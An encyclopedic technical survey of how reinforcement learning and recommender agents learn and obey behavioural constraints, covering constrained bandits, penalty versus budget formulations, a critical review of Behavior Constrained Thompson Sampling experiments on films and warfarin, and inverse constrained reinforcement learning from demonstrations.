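# Learning and imposing ethical constraints on recommender and reinforcement learning agents

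## Agents that learn from reward, and the limits that reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Many recommender systems are agents of this kind. The action is the film or article the system recommends, and the reward is a click or a rating.

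People often want such an agent to respect limits that the reward does not include. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, give the example of a parent who does not want a recommender to offer a child certain films, however much the child would enjoy them. They call such limits behavioural constraints. Research on them falls partly under machine ethics, which studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, and partly under safe reinforcement learning, which is typically applied to robots, vehicles and medicine.

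### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

The simplest setting for an agent that learns from reward is the contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about them only by playing them. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used the idea to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. For each visitor, the algorithm receives a list of numbers describing the visitor and the available articles (the context). It picks one article, records 1 for a click or 0 for no click, and updates its estimates before the next visitor arrives. It gets no feedback on the articles it didn't pick. On a log of over 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context. The same scheme fits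 a clinical trial, where the context describes the patient and the action is the treatment.

The agent sees only the reward of the option it chose, so it has to balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring others that might be better. Regret measures how well it does this. It is the expected reward of the best available choice minus that of the choice made, summed over all rounds (or sometimes averaged over them). If the best article for a visitor has a 10% chance of a click and the agent shows one with a 6% chance, that round adds 0.04 to the regret. Standard regret does not account for constraints, so a recommender that withholds a forbidden film incurs regret whenever that film has the highest expected reward.

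Thompson sampling is a widely used method for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the plausible values of each option, based on the results so far. Each round, it draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with three options. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. An agent that always chose the option with the best average would stay with the first more or less permanently. One that experimented purely at random would waste trials on the second, which is almost certainly inferior. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that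 each is the best, given the results so far. It therefore keeps trying the third option as long as that option has a real chance of being the best. The method was first proposed in 1933, for clinical trials. In a contextual bandit, the agent draws plausible weights that link the context to the reward and uses them to score each option for the person at hand.

### Decisions with consequences

In a contextual bandit, the agent's choice doesn't affect what comes next. What one visitor is shown, for example, has no effect on who arrives after them. In a Markov decision process, actions can affect what comes next. For an electric car driving home, the state is its position and remaining charge, and the actions are the roads it can take from there. Each action leads to a new state, which is partly random because of traffic, and arriving home brings a reward. "Markov" means that the current state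 contains everything needed to predict the next one.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it may involve chance. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

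A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost, which has a budget of its own. For the electric car, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes energy consumption as the cost and the available battery charge as the limit. In the notation of *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), J_R(π) is the expected discounted reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected discounted cost. With d for the budget, the task is to

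maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For a recommender, the cost could be 1 for every forbidden film shown and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, J_C is then the expected number of forbidden films shown.

A limit on expected violations constrains only their average. A budget of one violation per hundred recommendations allows a policy that errs once in every hundred for each user, but it also allows one that makes no errors for most children and shows a few of them dozens of forbidden films. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint, some of which require the limit to hold at every step or with probability 1. It counts the limit on expected total cost among the most popular and attributes this to its mathematical form, since cost adds up exactly as reward does and much of the existing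 theory carries over. Such a limit can still give some protection against single accidents. The chance of entering a forbidden state at least once is at most the expected number of visits to such states, so a budget of 0.05 visits per run limits the chance of a violation in any run to at most 5%.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and penalties

A hard constraint may not be violated for any amount of reward, while a soft constraint may be violated if the reward is large enough. The second term is not used consistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the budget d equals the lowest cost that any course of action can achieve (commonly zero). It calls a constraint soft when d is higher, because individual runs may then exceed d as long as the average cost does not. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs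 in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) instead uses "soft constraint" to mean a deduction from the reward in proportion to the gravity of the violation. With a budget, extra reward never justifies an average cost above d, whereas with a deduction, a large enough reward justifies any violation. It is clearer to call the first a budget and keep "soft constraint" for the deduction.

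*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues that hard constraints suit settings without chance, but that where chance plays a part, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. For example, even the most careful route home may run into a traffic jam that empties the battery. A film recommender, by contrast, fully controls which film it shows but has difficulty knowing which films the parent would forbid.

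Deducting a penalty from the reward is convenient because the agent has a single number to maximise and any standard learning method will work. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty coefficient sets the rate at which performance is traded for compliance, but does not specify how much compliance results. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be removed. Finding a coefficient that came close to this target took seven complete training runs, whereas a method that works with the constraint directly can do it in one.

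They also give a small problem for which no penalty coefficient works. The aim is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit less than 1. The correct answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. If we replace the limit with a penalty, we minimise cos x + c·sin x instead. The answer is then π/2 for any c below 1, which violates the limit, and 0 for any c above 1, which satisfies the limit but gives the largest possible value of cos x.

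This example applies only partly to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues point out that a constrained Markov decision process and its penalised form reach the same optimal value if the penalty coefficient is exactly right. A suitable coefficient therefore exists in theory, but nobody knows it before training, so designers still have to search for it. Designers can also penalise only the part of the cost that exceeds the budget, a classical technique that Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism. However, according to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this type typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient grows without bound, and large coefficients can make training noisier and the agent overly cautious.

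Ramirez and colleagues also make an argument about accountability that does not depend on the mathematics. If someone raises a budget from zero violations to five, others can see that the rule has changed and contest it. Lowering a penalty coefficient may have the same effect but pass for routine tuning. The researchers accept penalties for goals that are matters of degree, as many human preferences are.

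### What "ethical" covers

Balakrishnan and colleagues hold that laws, values, preferences, ethical principles, social norms and professional codes can all constrain an agent. In their medical example, a doctor does not want a decision-support system to recommend a drug that typically works, because of its effect on the patient's quality of life. All these constraints are independent of the reward.

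The reward cannot be relied on to convey these limits. In the film case the reward comes from the viewer, and a twelve-year-old may well give a horror film top marks. More such ratings would push the agent further towards recommending horror films, because the person who objects to them is not the one rating them. In the clinic, a reward for successful treatment favours the drug that the doctor wants to avoid. A designer could add the missing consideration to the reward by hand, but would have to decide how many good ratings outweigh one unsuitable film, which is the problem of the penalty coefficient again.

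A notion this broad also includes cases with little moral content. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) remark that many of the abstract test cases, such as a grid with forbidden areas, are hard to recognise as being about ethics. They also mention a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes. This makes no difference to the algorithms, because a ban on horror films and a dislike of certain dishes can have the same mathematical form. It does limit what the results prove, because learning to avoid some squares of a grid is not evidence of moral judgement.

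### Rules or examples

Designers can give an agent its constraints in two main ways. In the top-down approach, they apply an ethical theory or a set of rules to the decisions that the agent faces. In the bottom-up approach, the agent learns acceptable behaviour from data. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' bottom-up system, a parent setting up an account marks some films as suitable and others as unsuitable, and the agent has to generalise to the rest of the catalogue. Other systems are hybrids, such as GenEth, which derived explicit rules for medical dilemmas from the judgements of ethics experts.

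People can read and dispute written rules before the agent acts, but someone has to be able to write them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway. A small gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but the gap needs to be larger in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. An experienced driver judges this easily but would struggle to put it into a formula, whereas recordings of such drivers are comparatively easy to collect. However, examples don't show an agent what to do in situations unlike any of them, and they pass on the teacher's biases. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they reviewed came without a clear statement of who decides what is right, and they urge researchers to supply one.

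Early work in machine ethics was largely top-down. Within reinforcement learning, the review found mostly bottom-up methods and some hybrids.

### How the field divides

Vishwanath and colleagues searched for papers published before 4 January 2024 and found 605 results. The number they analysed is uncertain, because their introduction gives 62 and their description of the selection gives 48. The review's tables list about fifty different papers, which supports the lower figure. They classify the papers by the type of reinforcement learning, among other criteria. Counting the entries gives the following totals (a few papers appear in more than one row).

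| Type of method | How ethics typically enters | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods, including bandits | Varies from paper to paper | 14 |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | As an additional reward beside the one for the task | 13 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Through a reward worked out from an expert's behaviour | 7 |
| Constrained or safe reinforcement learning | As states or actions to avoid | 3 |
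| Decision processes with partly hidden states | Varies from paper to paper | 2 |
| Other | Varies from paper to paper | 5 |

Explicit constraints are thus rare in this literature. By the review's count, 22 of the same papers change the reward function and only eight change the policy. Much of what is called ethical reinforcement learning therefore expresses both the ethical requirement and the task as reward, which raises the difficulties described above in weighing one against the other.

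The categories are approximate. Two studies in which a Pac-Man player must not eat the ghosts fall into different rows, as do two papers by Balakrishnan and the same co-authors on behavioural constraints for online agents.

The division by ethical theory is even looser. The review assigns 13 papers to the values of human experts, 12 to deontology (the view that right action consists in following duties or rules), 11 to consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes) and four to virtue ethics, with five left unspecified. Most of the papers do not declare a theory, so the reviewers inferred one. They counted a paper as deontological if it encoded norms or rules, even if the agent then maximised a utility, and as consequentialist if it did not explicitly mention such rules. The consequentialist group is therefore partly a default category, and its size is weak evidence of what the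 researchers believed. The classification also cannot show which approach works best, since few research teams tested their agents in the same environment.

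## A recommender that learns from examples what not to recommend

Balakrishnan and colleagues designed their algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, for a teacher who can give examples but cannot write down the rule, and who will not be there later to check what the agent does. A parent setting up a child's account is in this position. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the algorithm as a film recommender.

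### Two phases and a weighted sum

The first phase lasts N rounds. In each round, the agent receives a context and picks an option, and the teacher marks the choice as allowed (1) or not allowed (0). The agent treats these marks as rewards and fits a linear model to them. Each option has its own weights, one for each feature of the context. The agent estimates how acceptable an option is by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

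Suppose the context has a single feature, which equals 1 for comedies, and the teacher allows comedies for a certain user. After n comedies, the agent's estimate for that user is n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 after three examples and 0.99 after 99. Its uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n + 1). The estimate for an option without examples starts at 0, the value of a forbidden option, but with high uncertainty.

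The second phase lasts T rounds. The agent now sees rewards but gets no feedback on violations. It builds a second linear model, this time for the reward. Each round, it draws plausible weights from both models, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, and gives every option the score

σ × (reward estimate) + (1 − σ) × (constraint estimate).

The recommender picks the option with the highest score, observes the reward and updates the reward model. The designer sets the trade-off weight σ. At σ = 1 only the reward counts, and at σ = 0 only the constraint does.

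For example, suppose option A has a reward estimate of 0.9 and a constraint estimate of 0.1, and option B has 0.6 and 0.95. At σ = 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.775, so the agent picks B. At σ = 0.75, A scores 0.7 and B just under 0.69, so it picks A. The choice flips at σ = 0.85/1.15, or about 0.74. Because the agent uses random draws, its choice will vary from round to round when σ is near that value.

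More generally, a forbidden option outscores an allowed one if its advantage in reward is more than (1 − σ)/σ times its disadvantage on the constraint. That factor is 3 at σ = 0.25, 1 at σ = 0.5 and one third at σ = 0.75. If the constraint estimates were exact (1 for allowed, 0 for forbidden) and rewards lay between 0 and 1, no forbidden option could outscore an allowed one at any σ below 0.5. The weighted sum would then act as a hard constraint below 0.5 and a soft one above it. Real estimates are inexact, so some violations occur at low σ too.

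The agent's knowledge of the constraint stays fixed throughout the second phase, so if teaching left it with a wrong idea about some option, the error is never corrected. Balakrishnan and colleagues state that violations grow more slowly than time at every setting except σ = 1. At σ = 0, however, nothing the agent observes in the second phase affects its choices, so its expected rate of violations must stay constant, even if it is low. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) describes an agent that observes the outcome on the constraint after every choice, updates both models, and considers only the options that pass a threshold on the constraint.

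### The two regret theorems

Both theorems build on *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012), which gave the first guarantee for Thompson sampling in contextual bandits. The guarantee applies when the expected reward is a linear function of the context. With d features, total regret after T rounds is then, with high probability, at most on the order of d^(3/2)·√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles this bound, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves, and it approaches zero as T grows. Balakrishnan and colleagues use a version that grows somewhat faster, as T^((1+z)/2) for a constant z between 0 and 1. G(T) denotes this bound.

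The first theorem measures the agent against the policy that earns the most reward, ignoring the constraint:

R(T) ≤ σ·G(T) + (1 − σ)·c·T·D.

Here c is the length of the largest context vector and D is the distance between the weights of the best reward policy and those of the learned constraint policy. The second term grows in proportion to T unless D is zero, as one would expect. If the constraint makes the agent pass over the best option in one round out of ten, at a loss of 0.3 each time, its average regret cannot fall below 0.03, so its total regret after 50,000 rounds is at least 1,500.

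The second theorem removes the linear term by changing the benchmark. The best policy is now the one that maximises a mixture of the true reward and the true constraint, with an ideal weight σ*. The bound becomes

R(T) ≤ max(σ*, σ)·G(T) + max(1 − σ*, 1 − σ)·G(N),

which grows more slowly than T. It does not say how to find σ*.

The proofs in Balakrishnan and colleagues' preprint have several weaknesses. In the theorem, D is written as the length of a sum of weights, which would not be zero when the two policies agree, although the derivation starts from their difference. The proof of the first theorem compares the best available reward with the chosen option's mixed score, but regret should involve the reward that option yields. It also applies Agrawal and Goyal's bound, which requires an agent that chooses by reward alone, to an agent that does not.

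The second theorem has a more serious problem. Its last term covers only the N teaching rounds, but an error that survives teaching can recur in all T rounds that follow. The bound also has no term for a designer who picks the wrong σ. In the example above, B scores higher under a mixture with σ* = 0.5. An agent running at σ = 0.8 picks A every time and loses 0.275 per round by the benchmark's measure, so its regret grows linearly. The bound is credible only if σ is already close to σ*. Neither theorem bounds the number of violations, which leaves that question to the experiments.

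### Recommending films

The first experiment uses ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation website. Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. They filled in missing ratings with predictions based on the ratings of similar users, so an algorithm produced some of the ratings that serve as rewards. They then assigned each user to one of seven age bands and set out in a table which of ten genres the agent may recommend to each band. If a film belongs to several genres, a ban on any one of them rules it out.

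The agent has no access to the table or the ages. It learns from marks on 200 films and then makes 50,000 recommendations from the rest. For comparison, another agent has the exact rules and skips every forbidden option, a technique called masking. The results below are for 50,000 teaching examples, averaged over five runs with different sets of teaching films. The last column shows the results when the agent chose its teaching examples by Thompson sampling instead of getting random ones.

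| Agent | Average regret, random examples | Violations, random examples | Violations, examples chosen by Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 0.222 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0 (constraint only) | 0.289 | 1.0 | 322.2 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.245 | 6.6 | 348.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.205 | 200.2 | 525.0 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.183 | 2,582.4 | 2,198.4 |
| σ = 1 (reward only) | 0.182 | 27,541.0 | 23,390.4 |

With random examples, the agent broke a rule about once in 7,600 recommendations at σ = 0.25 and about once in 250 at σ = 0.5. The reward-only agent broke one more than half the time. At σ = 0.75, the agent earned almost the same reward as the reward-only agent with less than a tenth of the violations, so most violations evidently added little reward in this setting.

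Small differences in regret are not meaningful. The agent with the exact rules uses no teaching examples, yet its regret ranges from 0.207 to 0.229 across the paper's film results, which gives a rough idea of the noise. With 100,000 random examples, the agent at σ = 0.25 had a regret of 0.222, against 0.229 for the agent with the exact rules, a difference well within the noise. The paper's table also lists 4.6 violations for the agent at σ = 0.25. Balakrishnan and colleagues highlight that this agent made no errors and outperformed the one with the exact rules, but the zero in the table belongs to σ = 0.

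The advantage at σ = 0.5 is harder to dismiss. With 100,000 examples, regret there was 0.193, which is 0.036 lower than for the agent with the exact rules. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the violations cannot account for this gap, because about 200 violations in 50,000 rounds can raise the average reward by at most 0.004. The agent with the exact rules also has to learn the rewards by trial and error, so an agent that follows the rules could achieve lower regret than it did. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not explain why the agent with the exact rules did worse.

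The experiment also differs from the problem it is meant to represent. In the bandit, the contexts are films and the options are users, so each round the agent is given a film and chooses which of the 100 users to recommend it to. A real recommender is given a user, such as a child, and must find a suitable film. In the experiment, if a film is unsuitable for a child, the agent can recommend it to an adult instead, and it will often lose little reward by doing so because another user likes the film about as much. An agent could even avoid violations by never recommending anything to the users with the strictest rules, and this would not show up in the regret or the violation count.

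The number of examples is also generous. The teacher gave 50,000 marks, or 500 for each of the 100 users, and so judged every combination of user and teaching film two and a half times on average, as there were only 200 films. The agent has separate weights for each user and does not know their ages, so what it learns about one twelve-year-old doesn't help with another. Few parents would mark 500 films, so the results with fewer examples are more relevant to them. Those results are still fairly good. With 5,000 random examples, or 50 per user, the agent at σ = 0.25 committed 258 violations in 50,000 rounds, about one in 200. With 100 per user, it committed 31.

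This version of the MovieLens data contains no demographic information (GroupLens, 2016), so Balakrishnan and colleagues drew each user's age at random, in line with the US census. An older and much smaller release by GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, does record ages, for 943 users. Because the ages are random, they are unrelated to what users like. Conflicts between what a child likes and what the parent forbids, which motivate the research, therefore occur only by chance.

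The rules are invented too, and their simple form suits a model based on genres, although they are not quite linear. If a user may watch comedies but not horror films, a comedy should score 1 and a horror film 0. Adding the two scores gives a horror comedy 1, although the rules forbid it. The model can only approximate such rules, for example by giving horror a negative weight. Violation counts were low, so the approximation was good enough here. A parent's real judgement may depend on things that no genre label captures, such as how a film ends, and the experiment does not test whether the agent could learn such judgements.

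### Recommending a dose of warfarin

The second experiment concerns warfarin, a common anticoagulant that is hard to dose correctly. This time the bandit is the right way round, with the patient as the context, described by 39 facts such as age and other medication, and a low, medium or high dose as the options. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two fictitious features, distributed at random among the patients, and supposed that warfarin would seriously reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both. For these patients the agent must choose a fourth option, no dose. Only the correct dose earns a reward, so the agent gives up any chance of reward whenever it obeys the constraint.

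The results for 20,000 patients, again with 50,000 teaching examples, are as follows.

| Agent | Average regret, random examples | Violations, random examples | Violations, examples chosen by Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 0.527 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0 (constraint only) | 0.732 | 135.8 | 92.8 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.523 | 182.8 | 2,704.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.393 | 4,173.4 | 4,940.8 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.368 | 4,988.8 | 5,049.4 |
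| σ = 1 (reward only) | 0.370 | 5,110.8 | 5,141.6 |

In their discussion, Balakrishnan and colleagues report about 75 violations per 1,000 choices, or 1,500 in total, at σ = 0.25 with 50,000 teaching examples. For that number of examples, however, their tables show 135 per 1,000 when Thompson sampling chose the examples and only 9 per 1,000 when they were random. The figure of 75 matches the row for 5,000 examples chosen by Thompson sampling. The discussion also reports nearly 20,000 violations for the other agents, but the tables show no more than about 5,100.

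That maximum is what we would expect if each fictitious feature occurs in half the patients, because a quarter of them, or 5,000 out of 20,000, then have both. If a correct dose earns 1 and anything else 0, the reward-only agent's regret of 0.37 means that it finds the right dose for about 63% of patients. Withholding the drug from a quarter of all patients loses a quarter of that reward, or about 0.16 per patient. This is almost exactly the gap between the reward-only agent and the one with the exact rules.

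Taught with random examples, the agent at σ = 0.25 performs about as well as the agent with the exact rules, so the learning method succeeds. However, it earns about a quarter less reward than the reward-only agent. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their agent can respect constraints without significantly degrading the reward, but this holds only in comparison with an agent that obeys the same constraints. They acknowledge that obeying the constraints had a large effect in some cases and leave the interaction between constraints and rewards to future work.

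The value of σ also matters far more here than with films. At σ = 0.5 the film agent hardly ever broke a rule, but the warfarin agent did so for over 80% of the patients who should not have received the drug. One probable reason is that the warfarin rule depends on two features occurring together, which a linear model cannot represent. With both features equally common and independent, the best linear fit gives a forbidden dose an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0, which leaves a smaller gap for the reward to overcome. A designer who had found σ = 0.5 safe for films could not have predicted this from the formula.

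### Why random examples taught better

Balakrishnan and colleagues expected Thompson sampling to choose teaching examples well and were surprised that random choices did better with films. At σ = 0, violations fell from 177 with 5,000 random examples to none with 100,000. When Thompson sampling chose the examples, violations fell from 787 to 224 with 75,000 examples, then rose to 489 with 100,000.

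An earlier result explains much of this. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied learners that experiment first and then must commit to one option. In their example, losses during a trial of a drug for a severe disease matter because every patient who gets an inferior treatment suffers, whereas in tests of a cosmetic cream only the quality of the product finally sold matters. They proved that, when there are many rounds, keeping losses low during the experiment limits how good the final choice can be.

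A learner that avoids losses soon tries options that look inferior only rarely. After n rounds, a good algorithm has tried each of them about ln n times, up to a constant factor. For n = 1,000, ln n is about 7, whereas a learner that divides 1,000 trials equally among ten options tries each one 100 times. The expected error of the final choice shrinks exponentially with n under equal sampling, but no faster than a power of n for the learner that avoids losses.

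The teaching phase resembles the test of the cream. When the agent proposes a horror film for a child and the teacher marks it as forbidden, no child sees the film. Thompson sampling limits the number of such proposals, although they take up only the teacher's time and the agent learns from them what it must not recommend.

Bubeck and colleagues proved their theorem for bandits without contexts, and they also found that algorithms built to avoid losses can do better when the number of rounds is small or moderate. A simulation in *Proportional Response* (2023) extends the comparison to contextual bandits. Over 50 runs of 5,000 rounds each, uniformly random data produced better policies than linear Thompson sampling, and two adaptive methods designed to produce a good final policy did better still. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) points out that a bandit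 can beat uniform sampling if it gathers more data on the policies that may be best. Random examples are therefore a sound default, but a method that chooses examples to find a good final policy may need fewer.

In the warfarin results, more teaching examples sometimes led the agent to violate the constraint more often. At σ = 0, Thompson sampling taught the constraint slightly better than random examples did in most cases. At σ = 0.25, however, violations with Thompson sampling rose from 1,488 with 5,000 examples to 4,714 with 100,000, close to the level of the reward-only agent. With random examples, they stayed between 164 and 211.

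The likely explanation is that the weighted sum depends on how much better one action is than another, while following the constraint alone requires only the right ranking, such as that withholding a dose from a certain patient is better than giving one. Once Thompson sampling has the ranking right, it rarely proposes a forbidden dose, so nearly all new examples of doses are allowed ones. A linear model fitted to these examples will rate doses as increasingly acceptable for everyone, until the forbidden dose scores only slightly below withholding it. A modest weight on the reward is then enough to reverse the ranking.

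How well the agent must learn the constraint depends on which errors matter. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) distinguishes between a policy that does well on average over all contexts and one that finds the best option in every context, which can take many more examples to learn. A count of total violations measures average performance. If only a few films belong to a forbidden genre, random examples will include few of them, and the agent can get them all wrong and still have a low count, though a parent might care about those films most. Balakrishnan and colleagues planned to let the agent question the teacher during the recommendation phase as well, so it could ask about an unfamiliar film when one comes up.

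## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

In the film experiment, the teacher marks options as allowed or forbidden. A demonstrator instead does the task while respecting the limits. The demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, so the learner has to work out what the demonstrator was avoiding.

Avoiding an option is evidence of a constraint only if the option would have brought more reward than the demonstrator's actual choice. Suppose a parent picks films for a child who loves horror films and finds films about opera dull. If the parent never picks either kind, they probably have a rule against horror films, but we can't tell whether they have one against opera films, because a parent without any rules would skip those too.

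*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same inference with a multi-step task. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal, and the quickest route crosses the lower of two bridges. A lion occupies that bridge in the real world but not in the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that learns only from the simulator will walk into the lion. One that has also watched an expert take the longer route can conclude that it must avoid the lower bridge, even if it doesn't know why.

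The learner has to know how much reward the expert gave up, so most methods take the reward as given. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from the agent's behaviour. That problem is already ambiguous, since any behaviour is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. Unknown constraints would make it more ambiguous, because an expert who avoids a bridge may be obeying a rule or may just dislike the bridge. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers assume a known reward to narrow down the possible explanations. Anwar and colleagues add that the main task is often easy to write as a reward, while what the agent must not do is harder to specify. In the example of the parent's films, the assumption means that the learner can predict the child's ratings, even for films the parent never picked.

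*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents an early algorithm that applies this reasoning directly. It generates trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones. Each of these must include an unsafe state and the demonstrations must include none, so the algorithm searches for a set of unsafe states that meets both conditions. Usually many sets do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the algorithm can rank these sets by a cost function but offers no way to choose one. Their method ranks constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations.

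### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry start with a model of how demonstrators would behave without the unknown constraints. It comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an approach first published in 2008, and gives each possible trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z.

Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how strictly demonstrators pursue reward. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the trajectory with the highest reward. At β = 1, a trajectory whose reward is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The model thus allows for demonstrators who usually, but not always, choose the best trajectory.

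A constraint removes every trajectory that violates it. The probabilities of the remaining trajectories all increase by the same factor so that they sum to 1. If the removed trajectories had total probability p, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely, and a set of N demonstrations that satisfy the constraint becomes (1/(1 − p))^N times as likely.

Suppose an unconstrained agent has a 60% chance of passing through a certain grid cell, and ten demonstrations all avoid it. Forbidding the cell makes each demonstration 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together 2.5^10, or about 9,500, times as likely. If the agent had only a 2% chance of passing through the cell, the factor for all ten would be about 1.2, so their avoiding it would be weak evidence of a constraint. If even one demonstration passes through a cell, forbidding that cell reduces the likelihood to zero. The most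 likely constraint is therefore the one that excludes the most probability without excluding any demonstration.

Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally plausible before seeing the demonstrations, so their method does not use background knowledge, for example that parents are more likely to object to horror films than to comedies.

Taken literally, the criterion favours an absurd constraint that forbids everything no demonstrator did. This is because deleting more trajectories always raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, as long as the demonstrations themselves remain allowed. Scobee and Sastry discuss restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints or penalising large ones, but they choose to add small constraints one at a time. Each candidate bans a single state, action or feature, such as all green cells. The algorithm computes the proportion of trajectories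 that would violate each candidate at least once. It adds the candidate with the highest proportion among those that no demonstration violates, then recalculates with that constraint in place.

This greedy selection may miss the best combination, but two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair. Longer lists remove at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

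To decide when to stop adding constraints, Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a set threshold. Under the model, forbidding something with a share p of the current probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). At a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry found to work well, a constraint must therefore remove more than about 9.5% of the current probability, and the cell in the example removes well over that.

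The number of demonstrations matters even though it does not appear in this formula, because more demonstrations leave fewer harmless cells unvisited. If 10% of the likely trajectories pass through a permitted cell, there is a 35% chance that ten demonstrators all miss it, and the algorithm may then wrongly forbid it. With a hundred demonstrators, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 38,000.

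Simulations on a nine-by-nine grid are consistent with this reasoning. The demonstrators had to take a short route from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the hidden constraints covered certain cells, moves and colours. The share of inferred constraints that were false fell as demonstrations were added. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the inferred constraints matched true ones, though the algorithm missed some. For example, it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and left, because demonstrators heading for the bottom right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed.

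Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide and learned the reward from earlier walks through the empty space, so they did not have to guess how strictly people minimise distance. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It left out some of the obstacle's cells, which the other constraints already made unlikely to be visited, and wrongly forbade three cells outside it.

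The method has two limitations that later work tries to remove. The probability formula is exact only if every action has a deterministic outcome, and the method can learn a constraint only if the demonstrators never violate it. For example, if the parent allows one horror film on Halloween, the algorithm will not infer a ban on horror.

### Training a classifier

Checking candidates one by one is feasible for 81 cells, but not for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Their method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, alternates between two steps:

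1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while avoiding whatever the classifier currently marks as forbidden.
2. Update the classifier, raising its output for what the expert did and lowering it for what the policy did.

Where the expert and the policy behave alike, the two changes in the second step cancel out. In Liu and colleagues' grid example, the policy first takes the direct path to the goal, which the expert avoided, so the classifier marks part of that path as forbidden. The policy then finds the next best path, and if the expert avoided that one too, the classifier marks more cells. This continues until the policy reproduces the expert's path.

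An additional term in the objective pushes the classifier's output towards 1, so that it forbids as little as possible. Training a new policy after every small update to the classifier would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse an older policy's trajectories for several updates. They reweight these trajectories to account for changes in the classifier and stop reusing them if the reweighting becomes unreliable.

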